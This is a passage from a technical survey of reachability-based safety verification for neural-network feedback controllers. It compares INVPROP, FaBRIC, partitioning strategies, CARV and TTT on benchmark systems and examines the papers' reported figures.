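The shifted version requires M to be a true lower bound. If a state falls below M, the ReLU replaces it with M, and the network no longer represents the real system. Kotha and colleagues compute M by interval propagation, which passes the range of the inputs through the network layer by layer.

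Limits on the control also fit into the network. To keep a control u between a and b, one can write

clipped u = b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(u − a)),

which takes two more ReLU layers. The paper doesn't print its clipping formula, but this one matches the layer sizes it reports for a quadrotor with six state variables and three controls. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the encoded network has layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3. Six extra neurons carry the state through the controller, and nine then carry the state and the three controls through the clipping.

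The final layer's width of three is harder to explain, since the next state has six variables. Perhaps the encoding outputs only the three position coordinates, but the paper doesn't explain this.

### Stacking copies for several steps

For a horizon of t steps, Kotha and colleagues connect t copies of this network and apply the target only to the last copy's output. The analysis is symbolic, so it does not replace the intermediate states with boxes. The last linear layer of each copy merges with the first linear layer of the next, so ten copies of a three-layer network make a network of 21 layers instead of 30.

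The last t − 1 copies in this network already appeared in the problem for t − 1 steps, and the states that enter them must still reach the same target in t − 1 steps. INVPROP therefore keeps the old bounds for those layers, apart from any that the merging changes, and optimizes only the new ones. Unlike BReach-LP and DRIP, it doesn't use the earlier estimate as the new target, so the estimate's excess area doesn't carry over in that way.

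In the running example, one-step analysis shows that the state just before the target lies in [−0.5, 1] if the analysis runs until its bounds converge. For two steps, INVPROP can keep that interval for the neuron in the second copy and tighten only the bounds in the first copy. Starting from the domain [−0.5, 3], successive rounds lower the upper limit on the starting state to 2.125, 2.020 and 2.003. The true limit is 2. ReBReach-LP, which links the steps but refines the relaxations only once, gives an upper limit of 2.157.

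The reused bounds hold only for states inside the domain of the earlier problem. If the first step can take the system outside that domain and a later step can bring it back to the target, the bounds may exclude a dangerous path. As with DRiPy, the operating region therefore has to contain every state on the way to the target.

### Ten steps on the double integrator

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on two linear systems from Rober and colleagues and compared it with ReBReach-LP. They ran both tests on CPUs, so INVPROP's speed in them didn't depend on GPUs.

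| Test | Method | Size of estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, ten steps | ReBReach-LP, with partitioning | 4,021 times the true area | 42.9 s |
| Double integrator, ten steps | INVPROP | 1.46 times the true area | 17.9 s |
| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP, no partitioning | Volume 64 | 11.8 s |
| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP, 15,625 partitions | Volume 0.064 | 662 s |
| Quadrotor | INVPROP | Volume 0.0000249 | 214 s |

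On the double integrator, INVPROP's estimate was about 2,750 times smaller in area than ReBReach-LP's, and INVPROP took less than half the time. The area ratio is approximate because Kotha and colleagues calculated the areas from a million random samples.

ReBReach-LP returns a box, while INVPROP used 40 half-spaces at evenly spaced angles. A box fits a slanted set badly, so some of INVPROP's gain must come from the better shape. But INVPROP's own estimate shrank by four orders of magnitude as the neuron bounds tightened, which suggests the tighter bounds mattered more. A fairer test of the bounds alone would have used boxes for both methods.

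These results don't show whether INVPROP is better than DRIP. Kotha and colleagues omitted DRIP because its implementation became unstable over ten steps, and the two papers apparently tested different controllers. Everett and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The network in the INVPROP paper has layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons after encoding, so its controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 if two neurons in each hidden layer carry the state. The backward horizons also differed, with five steps for DRIP and ten for INVPROP, so DRIP's 371-fold reduction in error and INVPROP's ratio of 1.46 aren't comparable.

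### The quadrotor and a disputed factor

For the quadrotor, Kotha and colleagues looked for the smallest box around the dangerous positions, which takes six half-spaces. Calculated from the volumes in their table, INVPROP's box is about 2,570 times smaller than the best one from ReBReach-LP, but the factor in their text is 257. INVPROP was also 3.1 times faster based on the times in the table, compared with 3.29 in the text. Both discrepancies remain in the version published at NeurIPS.

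A misplaced decimal point would explain the first discrepancy. The 0.064 is probably right, because it is the volume of a cube with sides of 0.4, exactly a fifth of the obstacle's width, and ReBReach-LP gets its 15,625 partitions by cutting each of six dimensions into five. The mistake is more likely in INVPROP's volume or in the factor given in the text. The safest reading is that INVPROP's box was at least a few hundred times smaller.

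The practical value of this improvement is unclear. Rober and colleagues had trained the controller to imitate a rule that pushes the quadrotor strongly outward when it nears the obstacle, so very few states should lead to a collision. The paper doesn't give the true volume of this set of states, and if the set is tiny, removing a small region from an estimate of it can make the estimate look thousands of times tighter. Rober and colleagues had already proved the scenario safe with 15,625 partitions, so the proof didn't need a tighter estimate.

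The speed comparison also depends on the baseline. Rober and colleagues certified the same scenario in 28 seconds by choosing the partitions more carefully, while INVPROP took 214 seconds. The runs used different machines and computed different things, but they make it hard to claim that INVPROP certifies this quadrotor faster.

### Cost, shape and nonlinear plants

Most of INVPROP's computation comes from revisiting every layer. Kotha and colleagues say that the time needed to refine all the intermediate bounds grows quadratically with the network's depth, compared with linearly for traditional forward verification. Each layer needs its own pass, and each pass gets longer as the network gets deeper. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN also takes quadratic time when it computes all the intermediate bounds itself, so the linear figure presumably refers to forward runs that get those bounds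 with less computation. INVPROP then repeats its passes for many gradient steps and several rounds.

Reusing old bounds is important because depth grows with the horizon. If INVPROP reoptimized every layer for each horizon from 1 to N, the total work would grow roughly as N³. Because it optimizes only the newest copy's layers, the growth is closer to N². This estimate assumes the number of rounds stays about the same.

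To save computation, an analyst can also apply the target only to layers near the output and use ordinary bounds for the rest, as Kotha and colleagues did for a large image network. This might lose much of the benefit in a stacked closed loop, because the layers near the output belong to the last steps before the collision, while the estimate concerns states at the input. Kotha and colleagues don't test this version on a control problem in their paper.

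Choosing directions becomes harder with more state variables. In two dimensions, 40 half-spaces can closely approximate a convex set, but the number needed to cover all directions at the same spacing grows exponentially with dimension. Kotha and colleagues therefore recommend boxes for larger systems. Boxes need only two half-spaces per variable, but they lack the slanted edges that made polytopes useful on the double integrator. DRIP carries the target's faces backward, which could supply better directions, since INVPROP accepts any direction c.

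As with DRIP, the result of one run is convex, so it includes any dents or gaps in the true set. A test on a classifier gives some idea of the size of this error. Kotha and colleagues bounded the two-dimensional inputs that the classifier confidently treats as similar to its training data. An exact MILP gave an estimate 1.47 times the true area, but took 1,562 seconds. INVPROP took 3.8 seconds and gave a ratio of 4.39, so relaxing the network made the estimate about three times larger. Splitting the input region into four and running INVPROP on each part reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. The union of the four results didn't have to be convex, so it could fit the set better than the exact convex estimate. Kotha and colleagues warn that this splitting might not scale to higher dimensions.

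Both control tests used linear plants, which become part of the network's linear layers without any error. A nonlinear plant would need its own relaxations, such as bounds on a cosine or a product of two variables, and each copy in the stack would add more. Bound propagation can in principle handle many such functions, but the paper's dual formula covers only ReLU networks, and the paper doesn't compare INVPROP with DRiPy on a nonlinear system.

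### α,β-CROWN and later work

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier that combines bound propagation with splitting neurons into their on and off cases. The verifier's usual purpose is to prove that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. INVPROP helps by constraining the output to be a wrong answer. If the constraints have no solution, no change within the allowed range can produce that answer.

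The gains on vision networks were much smaller than in backward reachability. On four networks that recognize handwritten digits, tested on 50 inputs each, adding INVPROP raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. On another vision network with 167,000 neurons, 116 cases needed tighter intermediate bounds. The original tool proved 48 of them within five minutes, and with INVPROP it proved six more.

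This difference makes sense because a robustness problem starts from a small region around one input, so the ordinary bounds are already fairly tight. In a backward problem, the input region may be the whole operating region, and the target provides most of the useful information.

Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and Marta Kwiatkowska developed another way to bound preimages at about the same time. Their method uses forward bound propagation and divides the problem into parts by splitting the input region or individual neurons. This work led to the PREMAP framework, which can produce both under-approximations and over-approximations and was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Kotha and colleagues suggest that the two approaches could be combined, with INVPROP tightening the neuron bounds inside each part.

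Stacking copies of the closed loop has also become a standard option in forward analysis. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes running CROWN either once per time step or once over a graph of all the steps. It also mentions adding the safety requirement as extra layers at the end of the dynamics, much as INVPROP adds the target to the end of its network.

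*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) presents a recent backward method for closed loops with nonlinear plants. It first poses nearly the same problem as INVPROP, minimizing and maximizing each state variable subject to the next state lying in the target. It then searches inside the resulting box for the largest region whose over-approximated next states all lie in the target. This gives an under-approximation, which is more suitable when the target is a goal than when it is an obstacle.

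*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) deals with recurrent networks, which keep a memory between time steps. The INVPROP paper doesn't test these networks. The 2026 paper uses hybrid zonotopes to represent sets of state pairs, each made up of a starting state and the state the system reaches a given number of steps later. The method can get both forward and backward reachable sets from one such set, so it needs no separate procedure for running the network in reverse.

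## Dividing the horizon between forward and backward analysis

Symbolic methods such as INVPROP avoid much of the error that builds up from step to step, but their problems get larger with every step they cover. One way to limit both the error and the size of the problem is to shorten the run in each direction. Akinwande and colleagues do this with FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification), which divides a horizon of N steps into two parts:

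N = F + B.

FaBRIC runs a forward analysis from the initial set for F steps and a backward analysis from the unsafe set for B steps, then tests whether the resulting sets intersect.

### The avoid check

To show that a system stays out of a target set for N steps, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute forward sets for times 0 to F.
2. Compute over-approximations P̄₁, …, P̄_B of the BP sets for one to B steps before the target.
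3. Check that every forward set misses the target.
4. Check that the forward set at time F also misses every one of P̄₁, …, P̄_B.

If both checks pass, the system is safe for all N steps. To see why, suppose a trajectory from the initial set enters the target at some time k ≤ N.

- If k ≤ F, the trajectory's state at time k lies in both the target and the forward set for that time, so step 3 finds an overlap.
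- If k > F, consider the state at time F. It lies in the forward set for time F and reaches the target after k − F more steps, which is a number between 1 and B. It therefore lies in P̄_{k−F}, and step 4 finds an overlap.

A system that passes both checks can't have such a trajectory. If either check fails, the question stays open.

Step 4 has to cover all the backward sets, not only the last. Suppose a system moves left by 1 at every step and the target is [0, 0.5]. The first three BP sets are then [1, 1.5], [2, 2.5] and [3, 3.5]. A forward set of [2.1, 2.4] does not intersect the third, but all its states reach the target in two steps.

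The proof also requires the system to stay inside the operating region from time F onward, since DRiPy finds dangerous states only inside that region. The forward run has no such limit, so the mismatch in the printed Unicycle figures, where the initial speeds lie outside the region, is less serious for FaBRIC than for a purely backward analysis. It would matter only if the car were still outside the region when the forward run ended.

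### Comparing the sets at one time or at many

The earlier method runs backward all the way to the initial set and takes its relaxation domain at each step from a forward set. FaBRIC uses forward sets only for its final checks. Its backward run starts from the operating region, and it doesn't pass any forward set to DRiPy. An analyst can therefore reuse the backward sets for other initial sets, but the backward run also spends time on states that the system never visits.

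Combining the ideas would be simple for an avoid property. After the forward run, the analyst could require the first state of the symbolic backward problem to lie in the forward set at time F. The solver would then only have to check whether any path leads from that set to the target, which takes one MILP for each possible hit time instead of two per state variable in every refinement round. Akinwande and colleagues don't test this version.

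FaBRIC also checks only one pair of sets for each time k. As shown earlier, a hit at time k is impossible if the forward set for time k − t misses P̄_t for at least one value of t. With F = 15 and B = 5, for example, FaBRIC fails if the forward box at time 12 overlaps the obstacle. Comparing the boxes at times 11 to 7 with P̄₁ to P̄₅ could still rule out a hit at time 12, and takes almost no extra computation.

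The running example shows why this can matter. With the cruder forward method from before, the forward sets at times 0, 1 and 2 are [2.4, 3], [0.9, 1.8] and [0, 1.35]. The plant is linear and DRiPy encodes the ReLU exactly, so it finds the true BP sets, [−0.5, 1] and [−0.5, 2]. The result for a horizon of two steps depends on the split:

- **F = 2, B = 0** fails because [0, 1.35] overlaps the target.
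- **F = 1, B = 1** fails because [0.9, 1.8] overlaps [−0.5, 1].
- **F = 0, B = 2** succeeds because [2.4, 3] misses both backward sets.

### Proving arrival at a goal

The ARCH competition benchmarks that Akinwande and colleagues adapted also require checking whether a system reaches a goal. FaBRIC proves that it does by showing that the forward set at time F lies entirely inside a backward set computed from the goal, so every trajectory is in the goal at time N.

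This backward set must be an under-approximation. In the running example, BReach-LP returned [−0.5, 1.214] for the states that reach [−0.5, 0.5] in one step. A forward set of [1.05, 1.1] fits inside that interval, but its states land between 0.525 and 0.55, outside the goal. The forward set remains an over-approximation because the proof must cover every state the system could be in.

Disturbances widen the difference between the two kinds of backward set. If a disturbance can shift the next state in the running example by up to 0.1 either way, the states that may reach [−0.5, 0.5] form the interval [−0.6, 1.2], and the states that must reach it form [−0.4, 0.8]. An analyst needs a set containing the first interval to prove that the system avoids the target, and a set inside the second to prove that it arrives.

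Akinwande and colleagues compute an outer box with DRiPy and search inside it for an under-approximation, using one of three methods:

- **SHARP** keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks its sides until a forward analysis shows that every state in the smaller box reaches the goal.
- **CRISP** samples points from the outer box, keeps those that reach the goal and fits the largest box it can inside their convex hull.
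- **CLEAN** looks for the largest box that contains none of the sampled points that miss the goal.

CRISP and CLEAN propose boxes from a finite sample, so a forward analysis must confirm each one. If the analysis cannot confirm a box, that box becomes the region for the next search. SHARP needs many more forward analyses, and because it keeps the centre of the box fixed, it can leave out states that reach the goal. In the running example, the whole interval [−0.5, 1] reaches the goal, but the largest interval SHARP can return when it starts from [−0.5, 1.214] is [−0.286, 1]. CRISP could return nearly all of [−0.5, 1].

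The extra computation can take a long time. Computing five steps back from the goal on the small Attitude controller took CRISP 5,297 seconds, CLEAN 13,828 and SHARP 18,041. DRiPy took 1,166 seconds to compute its refined outer set around the obstacle.

The resulting boxes can also be small. On TORA with the small controller, CRISP's five-step box had a volume of 0.000382, only 3.8 times that of the initial set. The forward set after 15 steps must fit inside this box, so FaBRIC can prove arrival only if the forward set has grown little or shrunk. SHARP's box was smaller than the initial set.

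*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) also uses MILPs to compute under-approximations for nonlinear systems and check whether they reach a goal. Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented its algorithm as a baseline. It found a box about 1.7 times as large as CRISP's on small TORA, but no usable box on Unicycle or Attitude. The Attitude runs drew up to 50 million samples from a six-dimensional region before memory ran out. CRISP samples only from DRiPy's outer box, which is much smaller.

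### From FaBRe to FaBRIC

The same four researchers outlined the strategy two months earlier, in January 2026, under the name FaBRe. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* contains the split into F and B steps, the arrival check and early versions of the three search methods. It has no experiments and no domain refinement.

FaBRIC's most important correction is to separate the states that may reach a target under disturbances from those that must. FaBRe defined the backward set of both goals and obstacles as the states from which every disturbance leads into the target. This is wrong for obstacles. If a gust can push a vehicle up to 1 metre either way and the obstacle is 0.5 metres wide, no state is certain to lead to a collision, so the backward set is empty and step 4 would pass for any system. Despite this error in the definition, FaBRe's outer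 boxes would still have contained the dangerous states, because its optimization problem treated the disturbance as a free variable.

FaBRIC also states the avoid check more precisely. FaBRe required the forward and backward sets to be disjoint "for all t" but didn't specify which forward set to compare with which backward set.

### Choosing F and B

Akinwande and colleagues assign at least 75 percent of the horizon to the forward run because they expect a backward step to take more computation. A forward step starts from a known and often small set of states, while a backward step has to search the operating region, and refinement repeats that search.

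| Benchmark | Horizon | Forward steps | Backward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 20 | 15, in runs of 10 and 5 | 5 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 47, in four runs of 10 and one of 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The forward steps use OvertPoly, which Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues developed for nonlinear plants in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025). Like DRiPy, OvertPoly uses MILPs, but it solves for the next state instead of the previous one. When it links many steps symbolically, the MILPs can become too large, even though it leaves out parts that can't affect the variable it is bounding. FaBRIC's shorter forward runs limit this growth.

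Backward steps were not always slower than forward steps, contrary to expectation. On the small Unicycle controller, DRiPy took longer for five backward steps than OvertPoly took for all 50 forward steps. But on the small Attitude controller, DRiPy averaged 233 seconds per backward step, while OvertPoly averaged 698 seconds per forward step. This comparison is rough because the runs had different time limits and steps vary in difficulty, but it suggests that more backward steps might have saved time on Attitude's avoid property.

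Precision can also favour a more even split. Consider again the system that rotates the plane by 45 degrees, where boxing makes each side √2 times longer at every step in either direction. Suppose the initial set and the target are both squares that extend 1 from their centres, and the analyst wants to rule out a hit at time 8. The boxes are disjoint only if their centres are further apart, in at least one coordinate, than the two half-widths combined:

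| Split | Forward half-width | Backward half-width | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 8, B = 0 | 16 | 1 | more than 17 |
| F = 6, B = 2 | 8 | 2 | more than 10 |
| F = 4, B = 4 | 4 | 4 | more than 8 |

With exact sets, any separation above 2 would be enough. The even split is the most precise, but two backward steps give most of the gain, so a large F is reasonable when backward steps are slow. A large F also suits contracting systems, because their errors shrink going forward and grow going backward.

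A system whose trajectories diverge may need a much smaller F. In the ground-robot example from Rober and colleagues, the forward box eventually covered the obstacle. FaBRIC's third step fails if F reaches that time, however precise the backward sets are.

Akinwande and colleagues leave how to choose F and B automatically to future work. An analyst could run the forward analysis until a box first touches the obstacle, then add backward steps until every possible hit time has at least one disjoint pair of sets.

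### Comparison with forward analysis alone

Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with running OvertPoly forward over the whole horizon. They timed FaBRIC separately on the goal and obstacle properties because each needs its own backward run. One forward run can check both properties, so the last two columns below add FaBRIC's two times together. All times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, obstacle | FaBRIC, both | Both ÷ forward only |
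|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 1.99 | 10.87 | 6.41 | 17.28 | 8.7 |
| TORA, medium | 2.21 | 10.09 | 6.61 | 16.70 | 7.6 |
| TORA, large | 3.29 | 16.70 | 8.92 | 25.62 | 7.8 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 | 0.44 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 | 0.45 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 | 0.27 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 | 1.8 |
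| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 | 1.9 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 | 2.1 |

For a single property, FaBRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster on Unicycle. On Attitude, it was about 1.7 times faster for the obstacle but slower for the goal. On TORA, the forward run was so fast that the backward steps only added time. With both properties counted, FaBRIC was faster only on Unicycle, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7.

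These totals may overstate FaBRIC's running time, because its two properties can share one forward run. Akinwande and colleagues don't state whether each time includes that run, but the TORA figures suggest it does. DRiPy took 5.17 seconds for five backward steps on the small controller, which leaves 1.24 of FaBRIC's 6.41 seconds for the forward part, about as long as forward analysis should take for 15 of the 20 steps. If each time does include the forward run, counting it once could raise the gain on Unicycle to at most 4.4 to 7.2. FaBRIC would still be slower on Attitude, since it took longer on the goal property alone than forward analysis took on both properties.

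The gain on Unicycle is oddly large, because FaBRIC replaces only three of the 50 forward steps. If its times include the other 47, those three steps must account for more than three-quarters of the forward-only time. The forward sets may have become much harder to analyse near the end, or a few solver calls may have reached their 600-second limit. OvertPoly's grouping of steps could also matter. FaBRIC's last forward run covered seven steps, but Akinwande and colleagues don't report the grouping for the 50-step run. Repeating that run with shorter groups would show how much of the gain comes from working backward.

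The results also list only times, not which properties the runs proved, so they don't show whether FaBRIC succeeds where forward analysis fails. Unicycle would be a weak test of this for obstacle avoidance. A car in the goal at step 50 has both position coordinates at 1.5 or above. Even at a speed of 2 it moves at most 0.4 per step, so three steps earlier both coordinates were at least 0.3, beyond the obstacle, which ends at 0.2. Proving that the car reaches the goal therefore also proves that it avoids the obstacle in the last three steps.

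Newer forward tools may also reduce how much time a split can save. Akinwande and colleagues tested their later forward verifier, CLIPPER, on a 50-step Unicycle problem with 500 hidden neurons, a different goal and no obstacle. CLIPPER took 79 seconds using a graphics processor, CORA, an established forward tool, took 13, and OvertPoly took 3,941. DRiPy's five backward steps on FaBRIC's medium Unicycle controller took 125 seconds, so adding backward steps to such fast forward tools could easily make the whole analysis slower. Backward steps might still improve precision. CLIPPER returns boxes, and its developers think wrapping error is the likely reason CORA did better on Unicycle. Stopping the forward run early and covering the last few steps backward would reduce that error.

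## Partitioning and where to spend computing time

Partitioning divides a problem in space, whereas FaBRIC divides it in time. The analyst cuts a set into cells, bounds each cell separately and takes the union of the results. If the cells leave no gaps, every dangerous state lies in one of them, so the union still contains the BP set.

The same methods give tighter bounds within each cell because fewer neurons are unstable over a smaller region. In the two-variable system, a cut at x₁ = 0 removes DRIP's remaining error because the only neuron is always inactive on one side of the cut and always active on the other.

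### Cutting the domain or the target

The analyst can partition either the relaxation domain (usually the box around the BR set) or the target set (the obstacle). Partitioning the relaxation domain tightens the relaxation directly, while partitioning the target requires a full backward analysis for each piece.

Cutting the target into smaller pieces tightens the first relaxation surprisingly little. In the running example, the target [−0.5, 0.5] has the BR set [−0.5, 2.5], which is 3 long. Cutting the target in half gives the BR sets [−0.5, 2] and [0, 2.5], each 2.5 long. Even a single-point target would have a BR set 2 long, because the control limits allow any input from −2 to 0.

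The advantage of cutting the target appears over several steps. Take the two-variable system again, where x₁ never changes, x₂' = x₂ − 0.5 ReLU(x₁), and the target covers x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The state (0, 1.2) never moves, so it never enters the target. For a two-step estimate, the analyst can cut the domain at x₁ = 0, which makes the relaxation of the first step exact. But the second step still uses a single relaxation over the whole one-step box. Under this relaxation, x₂ can fall by up to 0.25 at x₁ = 0, so the state appears to reach x₂ = 0.95, inside the target. More cuts in the two-step domain can't remove this state from the estimate. If the analyst cuts the target at x₁ = 0 instead, x₁ keeps the same sign throughout the calculation for each half, and both steps are exact.

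Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* why domain cuts eventually stop helping. The cuts tighten the bounds for the current step, but later calculations replace those bounds with looser ones that cover the whole box. An analyst could keep the separate bounds and link every cell at one step to every cell at the next, but nine cells per step would give 59,049 combinations over five steps.

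### How the number of cells grows

Cutting each of n state variables into c parts gives cⁿ cells. Five parts per variable give 25 cells with two variables, 15,625 with six and about 244 million with twelve.

The six-variable quadrotor shows what this means in practice. Five parts per variable was the coarsest uniform grid that proved it safe. HyBReach-LP solves up to two LPs per state variable for each cell at each time step, which makes 187,500 for one step. Rober and colleagues measured how much time they could save:

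| Version of HyBReach-LP | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid of 15,625 cells | 3,796 s |
| The same, with faster LP code | 2,064 s |
| The same, skipping LPs that can't change the answer | 1,365 s |
| Up to 750 guided cells, with both improvements | 28 s |

The largest saving comes from guided partitioning, which cuts only where a cut could shrink the final box:

1. Sample random states in the BR set, simulate them, and draw a box around those that reach the target.
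2. Leave the inside of this box alone. Any valid box estimate has to contain it, so tighter bounds there can't help.
3. Take the cell furthest from the box and cut it in two. If it holds any samples that reached the target, place the cut so that they all fall on one side.
4. If the LP constraints have no solution in a new cell, don't cut that cell again.
5. Repeat until the budget of cells runs out or no cell is worth cutting.

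The samples affect only where the cuts are made, so an unlucky sample wastes time but doesn't make the result unsound. On the double integrator, guided cuts took 2 seconds to reach the lowest error that domain cutting could achieve. A uniform 12 × 12 grid hadn't reached it after 5 seconds.

The 49-fold saving on the quadrotor may not carry over to other controllers. Very few states lead to a collision under the quadrotor's controller, so guided partitioning can discard most of the domain quickly. If dangerous states fill much of the domain, the analyst may need many more cells.

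### The hybrid partitioning strategy

The hybrid strategy cuts both the target and the domain. (The word has several meanings in this field. Here it means two kinds of partitioning, not forward and backward analysis, and not the mix of concrete and symbolic steps that some papers call "hybrid-symbolic".) The algorithm, HyBReach-LP+, works as follows:

1. Cut the target into a uniform grid.
2. For each target cell, compute a box around its BR set.
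3. Cut that box with guided partitioning and relax the controller over each piece.
4. For each piece, use LPs to find the smallest and largest value of every state variable. The path must pass through the boxes already computed for this target cell and end in the cell.
5. Draw one box around the results, relax the controller over it, and keep these bounds for the steps further back.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 back to the end of the horizon, then take the union over all the target cells at each time step.

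When the obstacle is split into pieces, each run covers only the states that lead to one piece. This keeps the boxes smaller, so the relaxations that the algorithm reuses are tighter.

Rober and colleagues tested this on the double integrator with the same controller as before. They measured the error five steps back and averaged it over five randomly placed targets. Splitting only the target gave the worst results for a given computing time. Splitting only the domain did better, but the error stopped falling at about 144 cells. Splitting the target into a 4 × 4 grid, with nine domain cells for each piece, brought the error close to zero.

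The last two set-ups each have 144 cells per time step and solve at most 2,880 LPs, so the improvement comes from where the cuts are. Overall, the paper reports nearly ten times less error for the same computing time.

As in the earlier BReach-LP tests, the error is measured relative to the tightest upright rectangle around the true set. The team also tried rotated rectangles, which fit the slanted sets better. With domain cuts alone, the error again stopped falling before it reached zero.

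All these measurements come from one system with two state variables. The number of cells in the target grid also grows exponentially with dimension. Splitting each variable into four gives 16 cells with two variables and 4,096 with six, before any domain cuts. For a larger system, the analyst would have to choose a few variables to cut, and the paper doesn't test how to choose them.

### Using refinement inside the cells

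Partitioning and domain refinement remove different errors. Refinement discards parts of the domain that can't reach the target, and its computing time doesn't automatically multiply with each added variable. But only partitioning the domain into cells can capture a concave part of the BP set's boundary.

Refining before cutting makes sense because the cells then have less space to cover. The analyst can also refine inside each cell by running DRIP with the cell as its starting domain. The induction proof still works when restricted to the dangerous states inside that cell. Everett and colleagues combined refinement with target cuts in their ground robot certificate.

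HyBReach-LP+ includes a little refinement, since it relaxes the controller again over each finished box. But it uses the tighter bounds only for steps further back, not to shrink the box itself. A version that repeated this step before moving on would be easy to build, but the paper doesn't test one.

### CARV

Cells and extra refinement rounds can both waste time on parts of a set that have no effect on the safety proof. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, use the obstacle to decide when a tighter set is necessary. Their algorithm, CARV, works forward from a known initial set:

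1. Compute the next forward box from the last one, using a fast concrete step.
2. If the box misses the obstacle, keep it, however loose it is.
3. If it touches the obstacle, recompute it symbolically from an earlier box that is itself the result of a symbolic step. Look back at most k steps, where the user sets k.
4. If it still touches, return to the initial set and work forward again in symbolic jumps of up to k steps.
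5. If it touches even then, stop without a proof.

Rober and How compared CARV with three other ways to tighten forward sets. One cuts the initial set into cells, one computes every set symbolically from the start, and one takes symbolic steps on a fixed schedule.

| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the initial set | 20.79 s | 540 s |
| Fully symbolic | 29.42 s | Out of memory |
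| Fixed schedule | 1.77 s, no proof | 9.71 s, no proof |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s |

This ground robot has nonlinear dynamics, three state variables and two round obstacles. CARV used only concrete steps until time 35, when a box first touched the second obstacle. Proving the same result with cells took a 6 × 6 × 18 grid, 33,696 concrete steps and all 32 GB of the computer's memory. Rober and How found that grid by trial and error, so a guided method might have needed fewer cells.

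CARV was also less sensitive to the choice of k. Of the values tested between 6 and 24, the fixed schedule succeeded only at 8, while CARV succeeded at 8 and above. Rober and How haven't proved that a larger k always works. They then enlarged both obstacles to see how tight the sets were. The method with cells could still prove safety when the radii grew by 0.11, and CARV could when they grew by 0.20 with k = 10 and by 0.29 with k = 24. No method that uses boxes could prove safety beyond 0.33, because by then even the tightest box touches an obstacle. For the same reason, CARV couldn't prove safety for the earlier ground robot, whose trajectories pass on both sides of the obstacle.

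Rober and How tested only forward analysis but say a backward version could work similarly, with the initial set in place of the obstacle. The analyst would take fast backward steps until an estimate touched the initial set, and only then compute a symbolic one. This would work only when the starting states are known.

### TTT

*TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) uses a time budget instead of the obstacle to decide where to spend computing time. Its algorithm starts with a search phase that computes the set at time 1 from the initial set, then the set at time 2 directly from the initial set, and so on. When another step would probably exceed the budget, the algorithm switches to symbolic jumps that cover about as many steps as its last calculation. The early sets are therefore very tight, which limits the error that later jumps can magnify.

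They tested TTT on forward analysis of a pendulum, the TORA cart and a car with two different controllers, all with nonlinear dynamics. The baseline was an earlier schedule that researchers had tuned by hand. For the car with 100 hidden neurons, they compared the total volume of the computed boxes with that of boxes around a million samples:

| Method | Total volume ÷ sampled volume | Time |
|---|---|---|
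| One-step sets | 37.7 | 10.3 s |
| Hand-tuned schedule | 4.90 | 400 s |
| TTT | 3.89 | 117 s |

TTT was 65 percent faster than the hand-tuned schedule on the other car controller, 24 percent faster on TORA and 21 percent faster on the pendulum, with similar or lower error. But Sidrane and Tumova ran TTT with many budgets and selected runs that compared well, so a user who must choose one budget in advance may save less time.

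A larger budget doesn't guarantee tighter sets either. The algorithm assumes that the time for a symbolic calculation grows linearly with the number of steps, but it can grow exponentially, so a run can exceed its budget. Sidrane and Tumova say the method applies equally to backward analysis, but they don't test it there.

CARV seems better for proving that a system avoids one known obstacle, because it doesn't spend time on sets that are already far from the obstacle. TTT is more useful when the analyst needs tight sets at every step, for example to check obstacles that will be added later. Rober and How compared CARV with a fixed schedule, not with TTT, so this preference is a judgement.

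### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Rober's doctoral thesis proposal, *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), extends CARV to a nonlinear quadrotor with six state variables. CARV proved the quadrotor safe in 32.48 seconds. A fixed schedule took 35.41 seconds and failed, and neither cells nor a fully symbolic analysis proved it safe. Rober also plans to use backward analysis while training controllers, for safety constraints that aren't convex, but the proposal gives no backward results. He planned to defend the thesis in May 2026. The Aerospace Controls Laboratory's *Nicholas Rober* page still lists him as a PhD candidate, and the 2026 project on it concerns attacks on perception networks.

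CLIPPER, the forward verifier from Akinwande and colleagues, uses concrete steps by default and recomputes a set symbolically only where a safety check fails, as CARV does. When it needs more cells, it uses gradients to estimate which split would improve the bound most. It can split a neuron, the initial set or the state at any later step.

Splitting a later state into cells helps for much the same reason as splitting the target in backward analysis. CLIPPER recomputes all the sets after the split separately for each cell, so the relaxations stay tight for the rest of the run. With 96 cells, this made the final set 1.4 times smaller on Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on Attitude than splitting only the initial set, but took 25 and 15 percent longer, respectively.

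### What to try first

Simulating many starting states is a quick test that can save a lot of computing. If any trajectory hits the obstacle, the system is unsafe, so further refinement cannot prove it safe.

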